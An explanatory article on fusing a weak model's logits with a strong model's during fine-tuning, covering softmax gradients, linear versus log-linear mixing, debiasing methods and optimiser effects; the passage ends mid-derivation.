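# Fusing weak and strong model logits during fine-tuning

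## What it means to train on two models' combined output

Fusing weak and strong logits is a way to train a neural network with the help of a weaker one. A network that classifies text, or writes it one piece at a time, gives every possible answer a score, called a logit. Ordinary training compares one network's scores with the correct answer and adjusts that network to reduce the error. In the fused version, the trainer adds a weaker network's scores for the same example to the stronger network's, then adjusts the stronger network to reduce the error of the combined scores. After training, the trainer usually discards the weaker network and uses the stronger one alone.

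### From scores to a gradient

Researchers call the raw scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns a list of logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. For an answer k with logit z_k,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The possible answers are a handful of labels in a classifier, but in a language model they are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. The language model computes a new list of logits at every position in the text.

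Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and, after processing "The capital of Australia is", gives Canberra a logit of 3, Sydney 2 and Melbourne 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The most important difference for fused training is the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus a given wrong token's logit. Canberra's margin over Sydney is 1, which makes it e (about 2.7) times as probable. Its margin over Melbourne is 3, which makes it e³ (about 20) times as probable.

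Cross-entropy measures how badly a model's probabilities fit a target. When the target is a single correct token y, it equals −log p_y, which is zero if the model gives y all the probability and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives this loss from maximum likelihood, so minimising it means finding the model under which the observed answers are most probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a model already trained on a large body of text. Given prompts paired with answers, it adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average cross-entropy over the answer tokens.

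How the loss acts on each logit takes two lines to work out. Putting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

loss = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, z_k. The second term gives exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. The first term gives −1 if k is the correct token and zero if it is not. The gradient is therefore p_k for every wrong token and p_y − 1 for the correct one. Written for all tokens at once it is

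p − e_y,

where e_y is a list with a 1 in the correct token's place and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient. It pushes each wrong token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability, and it pulls the correct token's logit up by whatever its probability lacks of 1. In the example, Sydney goes down with a force of 0.259, Melbourne with 0.035, and Canberra goes up with 0.295. (Strictly, training changes the network's parameters, and a change that suits one example also shifts the logits on others. But p − e_y is what each example contributes.) A course note from the University of Toronto carries the derivative one step further, to the weights of the network, and points out that it vanishes when the predicted probability equals the target.

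The gradient that lowers a wrong answer's logit shrinks as the model improves. Suppose further training raises Canberra's logit to 8 and leaves the other two unchanged. Canberra now has 99.7% of the probability and Sydney has about 0.25%, so the gradient on Sydney's logit is roughly a hundredth of what it was. Sydney is still the most likely wrong answer, but training on this example now does very little to lower its logit.

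### Weak and strong models

The strong model is the more capable of the two and the one kept after training. The trainer combines its outputs with those of the weak model, which can be less capable for various reasons.

The weak model may be an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved before training was complete. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a base language model as the weak model and a fine-tuned version of it as the strong one. The gap between the two can be narrow. On 200 examples from the training data, the weak model's top token had an average probability of 0.83, and the strong model's had 0.85.

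The weak model may simply be a smaller network. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) pairs BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, with TinyBERT, which has 4 million. The main test is natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. After fine-tuning on the same data, TinyBERT gets 67% of a standard development set right and BERT-base gets 84%.

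A weak model can also be a full-sized network that sees only part of the input. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) fine-tuned a BERT classifier on the hypothesis alone, although the correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The classifier reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI, a large inference dataset on which always guessing the most common label scores 34.2%. It had learned from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, who tended to write contradictions by adding "not".

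Weak models make different mistakes depending on how they are weakened. An unfinished checkpoint is often just less confident than the finished model, whereas a classifier that never sees the premise can be confident and wrong, and more training on the hypothesis alone will not fix this. A result from one kind of weak model may therefore not hold for another.

### Where a weak model can enter

In logit fusion, the trainer combines the weak model's output with the strong model's and compares this combined prediction with the correct answer. A weak model can affect a stronger one in other ways too, and accounts of "weak models helping strong ones" often don't distinguish between them.

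The strong model can learn to match soft labels, which are the probabilities that the weak model assigns to the possible answers, instead of the given correct answer. The weak model can also affect the training target less directly. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) describes a procedure in which a weak model's predictions scale down those of a separate teacher, and a new main model then learns from the teacher's altered output.

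The weak model can be used to choose training examples. As a baseline, He et al. deleted every example that the weak model got right and trained on the rest. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) used a gentler version that weights each example by one minus the probability the weak model gives to the correct answer.

The combination can instead act only at decoding time, when a finished model generates text. Chen and colleagues cite work on weak-to-strong search, in which small models steer a large model's output without changing its parameters.

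| The weak model enters | Path from the models to the result | The loss sends gradients to | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prediction | weak output + strong output → fused prediction → loss against the correct answer | the strong model, and the weak one if jointly trained | the strong model |
| the target | weak output → label; strong output → loss against that label | the strong model | the strong model |
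| the choice of examples | weak output → which examples count, and how much; strong output → loss against the correct answer | the strong model | the strong model |
| decoding | weak model + finished strong model → next token | neither | both |

Fusing logits and reweighting examples both direct the strong model towards cases that the weak one gets wrong, but Clark and colleagues built a dataset on which the two methods differ. They put a marker for one of the three labels in front of each hypothesis. The marker matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so a model could nearly always use it to rule out one label. A weak model that saw only the marker gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights came out nearly equal and reweighting worked poorly. A single weight per example can't record which wrong label the weak model has ruled out, whereas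 fused logits keep that information because they include a separate score for every label.

Chen and colleagues use the weak model both to choose training examples and to contribute to the prediction. On three mathematics benchmarks, their baseline averaged 54.4%. Example selection alone raised the average to 56.3%, logit fusion alone to 58.2%, and the two together to 59.9%, so logit fusion does not account for the whole 5.5-point gain.

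### Frozen and jointly trained weak models

Fusing predictions also requires deciding whether to update the weak model while the strong one trains. Clark, He, Sanh and their colleagues all freeze it. Its logits for a given example then never change, so only the strong model can reduce the error of the combined prediction.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both models at the same time but on separate losses. The weak model learns from the error of its own predictions, and the fused error updates only the strong model. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (2023) does the same, explicitly blocking the fused loss's gradient from reaching the weak model's predictions. Papers sometimes call this joint training, but in the stricter sense of the term, the fused error updates both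 models. The algorithm in *Weak-Driven Learning* does this before it discards the weak model. If either model can reduce the fused error, part of the learning may end up in the weak model and be lost when that model is discarded.

Chen and colleagues turned off their example selection and compared training both models jointly with keeping the weak one frozen. At the final checkpoint, the jointly trained version scored 68.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the version with a frozen weak model scored 63.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the scores were 86.4% and 86.1%. This comparison may be unreliable, because the paper's description of its logit measurements mentions a frozen weak reference and an update to the strong branch only, which does not match the published algorithm.

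### From products of experts to Weak-Driven Learning

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several simple models by multiplying their probability distributions and rescaling the result to sum to one, which amounts to adding their logits. For example, one expert could check that a sentence's tenses agree and another that singular and plural agree, and the sentence would score well only if it passed both checks. Hinton also remarked that separately trained experts need to be raised to fractional powers before they are multiplied, which means giving their logits weights below one. All the experts stayed in his finished model. In August and September 2019, He, Clark, Karimi Mahabadi and their colleagues used the product to rid language models of dataset shortcuts. They trained one expert alongside another that learned the shortcut,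 then kept only the first. Sanh and colleagues showed in 2020 that a small network could replace the purpose-built shortcut model. In February 2026, *Weak-Driven Learning* applied a weighted form of the combination to fine-tuning generative language models, with an old checkpoint as the weak model. Its stated concern was wrong answers rather than shortcuts.

It is not obvious why training on the combined output should improve the strong model. Only the strong model is kept after training, so any benefit has to be in its own parameters. Hinton's explanation of why products of experts work doesn't cover this case, because it relies on keeping all the experts. He explained that a product can fit the data well even when each expert assigns probability to the wrong things, as long as the experts do so in different places. The weak model doesn't add new facts either, since it has often trained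 on the same examples with the same labels, or on fewer.

Fusing the logits can at first make a good prediction worse. For example, the strong model described earlier gives Canberra 99.7%, and the earlier model gave it 70.5%. Averaging their logits equally gives Canberra 96.7%, with a loss about twelve times as large as the strong model's own. Yet Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that adding a weak model's logits during training raised BERT's accuracy at checking factual claims from 56.5% to 66.3%, on a test set designed so that a claim's wording gives no clue to the answer. Chen and colleagues report a rise from 64.2% to 69.1% over seven mathematics benchmarks for a language model with 4 billion parameters. Their result comes from a single run and includes the effect of example selection.

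Training subtracts e_y, which represents the correct answer, from the prediction p. Mixing in the weak model's logits leaves e_y unchanged but changes p and the weight that the strong model's logits carry in the mix. It is not obvious why adding a worse model's predictions should improve a better model. The altered prediction may steer the strong model away from shortcuts, or it may bring back wrong answers that training had stopped correcting. The weak model's predictions may also hardly matter, and mixing them in may mostly change the scale of the logits.

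## Linear and log-linear mixing

A trainer can combine the two models' predictions by averaging their probabilities or by averaging their logits. Linear mixing averages the probabilities:

p_lin = λp_s + (1−λ)p_w.

Here p_s and p_w are the strong and weak models' probabilities, and the mixing weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strong model's share. Log-linear mixing averages the logits z_s and z_w and then applies softmax:

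p_mix = softmax(λz_s + (1−λ)z_w).

Under both mixing rules, the trainer computes the loss on the combined prediction, but the strong model's gradient differs. In linear mixing, the weak model's output can only change how much the strong model learns from an example, while in log-linear mixing it can also change which wrong answers the strong model learns to avoid.

### Why averaging logits multiplies probabilities

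Softmax exponentiates the averaged logit of each token k, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(λz_s(k) + (1−λ)z_w(k)) = exp(z_s(k))^λ · exp(z_w(k))^(1−λ).

Now exp(z_s(k)) is just p_s(k) times the total that softmax divides by. That total is the same for every token, and so is the weak model's, so both cancel when softmax rescales the result to add up to one. This leaves

p_mix(k) = p_s(k)^λ · p_w(k)^(1−λ) / Z,

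where Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. The mix is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. With λ = 0.5, the numerator is the square root of their product.

The names are easy to confuse because a linear mix of logits is a log-linear mix of probabilities. Chen and colleagues accurately describe their method as "linearly mixing the logits", but it mixes probabilities log-linearly. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) train a deep and a shallow branch of an image classifier together and describe the branches' outputs as "linearly combined and trained as a product of experts". They add the branches' internal features, each with weight 1, and feed the sum to a shared output layer. If that layer is linear, adding the features also adds the logits (apart from a constant term), so this too is log-linear mixing. Some papers add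 log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same result because a log-probability is a logit minus a constant, and softmax removes the constant.

### What each rule preserves

Statisticians call these rules the linear and the logarithmic opinion pool and use them to merge several experts' forecasts into one. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys this work. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, the linear pool is the most widely used method, in fields from meteorology to medical diagnosis, and often outperforms more sophisticated ones.

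The linear and log-linear mixes differ most when one model gives an answer almost no probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the strong model gives each 50% but the weak model gives the first only one chance in a million. With λ = 0.5, the linear mix gives the first answer 25% and the log-linear mix gives it 0.1%. An answer that either model rates as likely keeps substantial probability in the linear mix, but it also needs some probability from the other model to do so in the log-linear mix.

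Heskes points out in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools* that if one expert assigns an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the other experts predict. He considers this a drawback only if the individual estimates are careless. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a classifier that has learned a shortcut can give the correct answer a probability close to zero, so the drawback matters when one of the models is weak.

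Heskes also derives the logarithmic pool from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. The divergence of a distribution p from an expert's distribution p_a is the average of log(p/p_a) over answers drawn from p. It becomes very large if p assigns substantial probability to an answer that p_a nearly rules out. The logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted average divergence from the experts, so it assigns little probability to such answers. Minimizing the weighted average divergence in the opposite direction, from each expert to the pool, gives the linear pool, which has to cover every answer to which any expert assigns high probability.

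The logarithmic pool also fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose both models receive the same new evidence, and each multiplies its probability for every answer k by a likelihood l(k) and rescales. Pooling the updated predictions gives

(p_s(k)·l(k))^λ · (p_w(k)·l(k))^(1−λ) = l(k) · p_s(k)^λ · p_w(k)^(1−λ),

which is also what you get by pooling first and updating afterwards. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions no other pool has this property. It depends on the weights adding up to one. A product of experts, which gives both models weight 1, would count the shared evidence twice. This matters when the weak and strong models have trained on the same examples, since much of what they have learned is then shared.

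In linear mixing, a token's combined probability depends only on the probabilities the two models give that token. The combined probability of Canberra, for example, doesn't depend on how the weak model divides the remaining probability between Sydney and Melbourne. In log-linear mixing it does, because the normalizer Z sums over every token. However, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities in a log-linear mix depends only on those two tokens. The log of that ratio, the combined margin, is λ times the strong model's margin plus 1−λ times the weak model's.

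### The gradient on the strong model's logits

In log-linear mixing, the gradient on the combined logits is p_mix − e_y, just as it is p − e_y in ordinary training. The combined logit of each token changes by λ when the strong model's logit changes by 1. By the chain rule, the gradient on the strong logits is

λ(p_mix − e_y).

Linear mixing takes another step. The loss is −log p_lin(y), and only the first term of p_lin(y) = λp_s(y) + (1−λ)p_w(y) depends on the strong model. Differentiating with respect to the strong model's logit for token k gives

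−(λ / p_lin(y)) · ∂p_s(y)/∂z_s(k).

The derivative of a softmax probability is p_s(y)(1 − p_s(y)) if k is the correct token and −p_s(y)p_s(k) if it is not. Substituting these and writing the result for all tokens at once gives

r(p_s − e_y), with r = λp_s(y) / p_lin(y).

The bracket is the ordinary SFT gradient, so linear mixing only multiplies it by r. If we pick the strong model with probability λ or the weak one with probability 1−λ, then sample an answer from that model, r is the probability that the answer came from the strong model, given that it is correct. Because r lies between 0 and 1, linear mixing never gives a larger gradient than SFT for the same strong model.

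The weak model affects r only through p_w(y), its probability for the correct token. Linear mixing therefore amounts to reweighting examples, much like the method of Clark and colleagues, which weights each example by 1 − p_w(y). But r also depends, unhelpfully, on the strong model, and shrinks as that model does worse on an example. Suppose the strong model gives the correct token a probability of 1% and the weak model gives it 50%. With λ = 0.5, r is about 0.02, so the strong model gets 2% of its ordinary gradient on an example it has badly wrong, whereas Clark and colleagues' method would give that example a weight of 0.5.

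### A three-token example

This example uses invented logits, not results from a trained model. It has three tokens, and the first is correct. The strong model's logits are (4, 1, 0) and the weak model's are (1, 1.5, 0), so the weak model assigns a higher probability to the second token than to the correct one. The mixing weight is 0.5.

| Training on | Probabilities in the loss | Gradient on the strong logits |
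|---|---|---|
| the strong model alone (SFT) | (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) | (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017) |
| the log-linear mix | (0.731, 0.209, 0.060) | (−0.135, 0.105, 0.030) |
| the linear mix | (0.634, 0.297, 0.070) | (−0.047, 0.034, 0.013) |

Linear mixing gives the correct token a lower combined probability than log-linear mixing does, yet it also gives the strong model a smaller gradient. The weight r is 0.468/0.634, or 0.74, so every entry of the gradient under linear mixing is 74% of its SFT value. Log-linear mixing roughly doubles the SFT gradient, even after multiplication by λ. It also raises the ratio of the second token's gradient to the third's to 3.5, from 2.7 under both SFT and linear mixing.

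Swapping the weak model's logits for the two wrong tokens gives (1, 0, 1.5), which makes the third token its most likely. Its probability for the correct token is still 0.332, and the linear gradient is unchanged. The log-linear gradient becomes (−0.118, 0.052, 0.066), so the gradient on the second token has halved and the gradient on the third has more than doubled. If the weak model helps by identifying particular wrong answers, the mixing must therefore be log-linear or follow some other rule that uses the weak model's probabilities for wrong tokens.

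The two rules also differ in how they treat a jointly trained weak model. If λ is 0.5, log-linear mixing gives both models the same gradient on their logits, while linear mixing gives each model its own. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) considers this an advantage of linear mixing. In the original example, the linear gradient on the weak model's logits is (−0.175, 0.143, 0.032), nearly four times as large as the strong model's. That may suit an ensemble that keeps all its members, but here most of the correction would go to the weak model, which the trainer is about to discard.

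### One loss on the average, or an average of two losses

A trainer could also calculate a separate loss for each model and average the losses, but this removes the weak model's influence. With a fixed λ, the gradient on the strong logits is λ(p_s − e_y), which is SFT with a smaller step. This method is easy to confuse with log-linear mixing because both average log-probabilities, and they differ only in that log-linear mixing rescales the result by Z. Jeffares and colleagues describe an earlier study of jointly trained ensembles that reported poor results from averaging scores and excellent ones from averaging log-probabilities or losses. Later work showed that the networks in the successful cases had trained independently.

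Heskes shows that the loss of a log-linear mix equals the weighted average of the models' separate losses minus a term he calls the ambiguity, which is never negative and grows as the models disagree more. For a single example, the ambiguity is −log Z. In the three-token example, the strong model's loss is 0.066 and the weak model's is 1.104. Their average is 0.585 and the ambiguity is 0.271, so the loss of the mix is 0.314.

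The gradient splits in the same way:

λ(p_mix − e_y) = λ(p_s − e_y) + λ(p_mix − p_s).

The first term comes from the averaged losses and is a scaled-down SFT gradient. The second comes from the ambiguity and contains the entire contribution of a frozen weak model.

The ambiguity can lower the fused loss without improving the strong model, so a low fused loss is not enough to show that the strong model has become better on its own. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), which applies the technique to decoding speech from brain recordings, points out that for a given combined prediction, any extra disagreement between the individual predictions comes with a matching loss in their accuracy. If the weak model is frozen, its loss can't change, so all of the lost accuracy is in the strong model's predictions.

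Experiments on ensembles give some reason for caution about joint training. Jeffares and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers on ImageNet, either independently or on the loss of their combined prediction. Independent training did better for all eight architectures. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. They suggest that jointly trained members shift their outputs in opposite directions, which creates disagreement on the training data without changing the average. *Logit Averaging During Training* averages a decoder's predictions over several trials. It also found individual predictions more extreme than separate training would favour, but the method worked well, and the paper leaves open why it succeeds where ensembles fail.

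Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared both mixing rules as training losses for ensembles of four or five networks. On CIFAR-10, training on averaged scores gave 79.3% accuracy and training on averaged probabilities gave 77.1%. With AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet, the figures were 56.6% and 49.8%. Training the networks independently beat both rules, with 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and 59.9% on ImageNet. These results suggest that averaged probabilities are harder to train on, but they measure whole ensembles of similar networks, so they don't show what a single strong member would have learned from a weak partner.

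### Mowst and Mowst*

In *Mixture of Weak & Strong Experts on Graphs*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2023) pair a weak model with a strong one to classify the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a social network. The weak model is a small network that uses only a node's own features. The strong model is a graph neural network, which also uses the node's neighbours. They tried both an average of two losses and a single loss on averaged probabilities. Both models stay in use after training.

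Mowst and its variant Mowst* set the mixing weight separately for each node. Both compute a confidence C from the weak model's prediction. C is 0 when the prediction is uniform and rises as the prediction becomes more certain. The weak model gets weight C and the strong model gets 1−C, which corresponds to λ. Mowst averages the two models' losses with these weights. Mowst* instead averages their probabilities and computes one loss from the result, so it is linear mixing with a λ that varies by node.

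In Mowst, the strong model's gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by 1−C, while in Mowst* the multiplier is r. Suppose C is 0.8 and the strong model gives the correct class a probability of 60%. The multiplier in Mowst is then 0.2, whether the weak model is confidently right or confidently wrong. In Mowst* it is 0.14 if the weak model gives the correct class 95%, and 0.94 if it gives that class 1%. Because Mowst* uses a single loss on the averaged prediction, the strong model keeps learning where the weak model is confidently wrong.

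Training in Mowst should make such mistakes less common. Zeng and colleagues show that if the weak model can't match the strong one on a group of nodes, it minimises the loss by guessing uniformly there, which sets C to zero. They also describe how reweighting alone could help. The weak model may overfit a few nodes with misleading neighbourhoods, so that C rises on them and the strong model trains on cleaner data. The weak model then helps by removing noisy examples, without contributing anything about the wrong answers.

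Because −log is a convex function, the Mowst* loss is never higher than the Mowst loss for the same predictions. Zeng and colleagues call Mowst* theoretically better on these grounds, but two different losses are not directly comparable as measures of quality, and test accuracy gives no clear winner. These are averages over ten runs with a standard graph network as the strong model:

| Version | How the models train | Flickr | pokec | twitch-gamer |
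|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowst | in turn, one fixed while the other trains | 54.62% | 77.12% | 63.74% |
| Mowst | together | 53.47% | 76.62% | 63.44% |
| Mowst* | together | 53.94% | 77.28% | 63.59% |

Mowst does best on two of the three graphs, but only when its models train in turn, a schedule Mowst* never uses. When both versions train their models together, Mowst* is ahead on all three graphs, by 0.47, 0.66 and 0.15 points, though the 0.15-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs. So the single loss seems to give Mowst* a slight advantage, which training the models in turn can outweigh.

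### Shared vocabulary and logit scale

Both mixing rules combine the outputs entry by entry, so each position must stand for the same answer in both lists. This is easy for classifiers, which need only the same set of labels and can read quite different inputs, as in Mowst. Language models need the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. If one model treats "Canberra" as a single token and another splits it in two, their lists don't correspond, and neither do their positions in the text. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using two checkpoints of the same model.

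Adding a constant to all of a model's logits doesn't change either mix, but multiplying them by a constant changes both. If the weak logits in the three-token example double from (1, 1.5, 0) to (2, 3, 0), the weak model's ranking of the tokens stays the same. But in the log-linear mix, the second token's probability rises from 21% to 26% and the third's falls from 6% to 3.5%. In the linear mix, the weight r rises from 0.74 to 0.78.

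A product of experts differs from an equal log-linear mix only in scale. Adding the logits with weight 1 gives twice their average, which makes the combined prediction sharper. In the original example, the sum is (5, 2.5, 0), and the gradient on the strong logits is (−0.082, 0.075, 0.006). The third token's gradient is smaller than under SFT, whereas with the equal mix it was larger. Results from the debiasing papers, which mostly use the product, may therefore not carry over to an average with λ = 0.5.

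Differences in scale can also affect which rule works better. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines separately trained classifiers for different types of input, such as sound and video, in ensembles of two to eight. On the CREMA-D dataset, averaging the raw logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging the raw probabilities gave the lowest. Calibrating each type of model first, by dividing its logits by a constant chosen on validation data, closed part of this gap, so some of it came from badly scaled predictions. The comparison doesn't include calibrated logits, so it's unclear whether calibration would also improve logit averaging.

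The raw length of a logit vector (the square root of the sum of squares) can mislead as a measure of scale, because it includes a constant that softmax ignores. Chen and colleagues measured this length before fused training and found that the weak model's was larger, 1,979 against 1,866. With each vector's mean subtracted, the strong model's was larger, 1,240 against 1,191. These centered lengths suggest that the two models have nearly the same scale and that λ = 0.5 is close to an equal mix. But they cover the whole vocabulary, and most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. Two models can have the same centered length and still differ in their margins over the few plausible wrong tokens, and those margins determine how much each model contributes to the gradient.

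## How the mixing weight changes the gradient

Under log-linear mixing, the gradient on the strong logits is λ(p_mix − e_y). The mixing weight λ multiplies the whole gradient, so a lower λ weakens it. But λ also affects p_mix, and a lower λ can give wrong tokens more probability, which strengthens the gradient on them. Because the strong logits are multiplied by λ in the fused logits, a lower λ also means they have to change more to produce the same change in the fused prediction.

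A small example with invented logits shows all three effects. It has three tokens, and the first is correct. The strong model's logits are (4, 1, 0) and the weak model's are (3, 1, 0), so the weak model ranks the tokens in the same order but gives the correct one a slightly lower probability. The correct token's margin over the second token is 3 in the strong model and 2 in the weak model.

| λ | Second token's fused probability | Gradient on its strong logit | Strong margin needed for a fused margin of 3 |
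|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SFT) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.023 | 6 |

As λ falls, the second token's fused probability rises, but not fast enough to make up for the multiplier. Fusing with a weak model that is less sure than the strong one therefore reduces the gradient on the second token, from 0.047 in SFT to 0.037 at λ = 0.5.

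The last column assumes that the weak model is frozen, so the strong margin must rise by 1/λ to raise the fused margin by 1. At λ = 0.25, the strong margin has to double from 3 to 6 before the fused margin reaches 3. The gradient in fused training may therefore be smaller than in SFT at first, but continue after the SFT gradient has nearly vanished.

### Why Adam cancels the multiplier

The multiplier's effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each parameter moves by the learning rate times its gradient. Scaling the gradient is then equivalent to scaling the learning rate, as *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out. With λ set to 0.5, doubling the learning rate would undo the multiplier.

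Adam, the optimiser on which much language model training relies, makes this correction automatically. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares. After correcting both for having started at zero, it moves the parameter by

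α · m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero.

Multiplying every gradient by a constant c changes the average m to cm, v to c²v, and √v to c√v. If ε is zero, c cancels and the step stays the same. The multiplier λ cancels from the strong model's updates in the same way. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that this requires ε to be zero and the scaling factor to be constant over all steps.

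In practice ε is not zero, but it usually makes little difference. If a parameter's gradients are around 10⁻⁴, halving them shortens its steps by about 0.01%. If they are around 10⁻⁸, the same size as ε, halving them shortens the steps by a third. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found gradients near the default ε at the largest scale and learning rate it tested, which shrank the updates. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that averaging gradients over a batch could make them so small that the scale of the loss began to matter. Setting ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many of the experiments prevented this.

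Gradient clipping is another exception. Before each update, many trainers shrink the whole gradient if its length exceeds a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to 1.0. Multiplying the gradient by λ and then clipping it at 1 has the same effect as clipping the original gradient at 1/λ and then multiplying it by λ, so λ = 0.5 effectively doubles the threshold. Suppose the SFT gradients of two batches have lengths 0.5 and 2. Without scaling, clipping cuts the longer one to 1, twice the length of the other. If λ halves both gradients first, their lengths are 0.25 and 1, so neither is clipped and the longer one stays four times as long. Adam preserves this difference, so a lower λ gives unusually large gradients more influence.

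If the trainer switches from SFT to fused training and keeps Adam's running averages, the scaling factor drops from 1 to λ while v, the average of squared gradients, still reflects the larger SFT gradients. The steps are then too short until the old gradients fade from v. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, their contribution to v takes about 690 steps to halve, while one pass through Chen and colleagues' 111,657 mathematics examples takes only about 218 steps in batches of 512. Resetting the optimiser before fused training avoids the problem.

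Adam also changes the effect of λ in joint training. In SGD, the strong model's updates are multiplied by λ and the weak model's by 1−λ, so λ affects how fast each model learns. Adam scales each parameter's update using running averages of that parameter's own gradients, and the two models share no parameters, so both multipliers cancel. λ still weights each model's change in the fused logits. The strong model's contribution to the fused change therefore scales roughly with λ under Adam, but with λ² under SGD, where the multiplier and the mixing each supply one factor of λ. Chen and colleagues use the SGD form to derive a "crossover" value of λ, above which the strong model contributes more than the weak one, although they train with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

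Adam cancels only a factor that is common to all of a parameter's gradients. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows this for networks with a shared body and a separate output head for each task. A constant weight on one task's loss cancels in that task's head but not in the shared body, where it changes the balance between tasks. In fused training, all tokens and examples share the strong model's parameters, so Adam can't cancel a change that affects some tokens or examples more than others. For the same reason, it can't cancel differences between the mixing weights in debiasing methods that learn a separate weight for each example.

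### How the weak model changes the fused prediction

Chen and colleagues analyse how mixing changes p_mix. They start from the fused margin over a wrong token k, which is the weighted average

m_mix(k) = λ·m_s(k) + (1−λ)·m_w(k),

where m_s and m_w are the strong and weak models' margins. The fused margin therefore lies between the two.

They call k a hard negative if the weak model's margin over it is smaller than the strong model's. A token can be a hard negative even if the weak model gives it a low probability. In the example above, both wrong tokens are hard negatives, including the third token, which has a probability of only 4% under the weak model.

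Their Theorem 1 says that if the weak model's margin is no larger than the strong model's for every wrong token, the fused prediction gives wrong tokens at least as much total probability as the strong model does. To prove it, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula for the correct token by exp(z_y):

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−m(k))),

where the sum runs over the wrong tokens. By assumption, no weak margin is larger than the corresponding strong one, so no fused margin is either. Every term exp(−m(k)) is therefore at least as large in the fused prediction as in the strong model's. The denominator is at least as large too, so the correct token's probability can't be higher, and the wrong tokens share whatever it has lost. In the example with λ = 0.5, the correct token falls from 93.6% to 89.9%.

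Theorem 1 can apply even when the weak model is completely uninformative. Suppose the weak model's logits are (0, 0, 0), which gives every token the same probability. All its margins are zero, so the condition holds whenever the strong model ranks the correct token first. With λ = 0.5, the gradient on the strong model's second logit is 0.082, more than twice the 0.037 from the more informative weak model. The theorem therefore can't show that a weak model helps by identifying plausible mistakes.

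Theorem 1 concerns the total probability of wrong tokens, and a single hard negative can still lose probability. Corollary 2 gives the condition for one token. In any softmax prediction, a wrong token's probability is p_y·exp(−m(k)). Let Δ be the strong model's margin over k minus the weak model's. The fused margin is then smaller than the strong one by (1−λ)Δ, and dividing the fused probability by the strong model's gives

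p_mix(k) / p_s(k) = [p_mix(y) / p_s(y)] · exp((1−λ)Δ).

The token's probability rises or stays the same if the right-hand side is at least 1, which means

p_mix(y) / p_s(y) ≥ exp(−(1−λ)Δ).

Chen and colleagues present this as a sufficient condition, but their proof shows that it is also necessary.

The condition can fail when the weak model assigns a high probability to a different wrong token. With strong logits still at (4, 1, 0) and weak logits of (3, 0.5, 7), the second token is still a hard negative, with a strong margin of 3 and a weak margin of 2.5. But the weak model's high logit for the third token gives that token about half of the fused probability at λ = 0.5. The second token's probability therefore falls from 4.7% to 3.1%, even though its margin has shrunk.

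### When the strong model's gradient grows

Theorem 1 and Corollary 2 compare p_mix with p_s. The gradient on a wrong token's logit is p_s(k) in SFT, but λ·p_mix(k) for the strong model in fused training. Chen and colleagues include λ in their formulas for the logit updates but omit it when they conclude that a higher p_mix amplifies the strong model's gradient compared with SFT.

The following derivation puts λ back and is not a result from their paper. Multiplying the ratio above by λ gives the change in the gradient that reaches the strong model:

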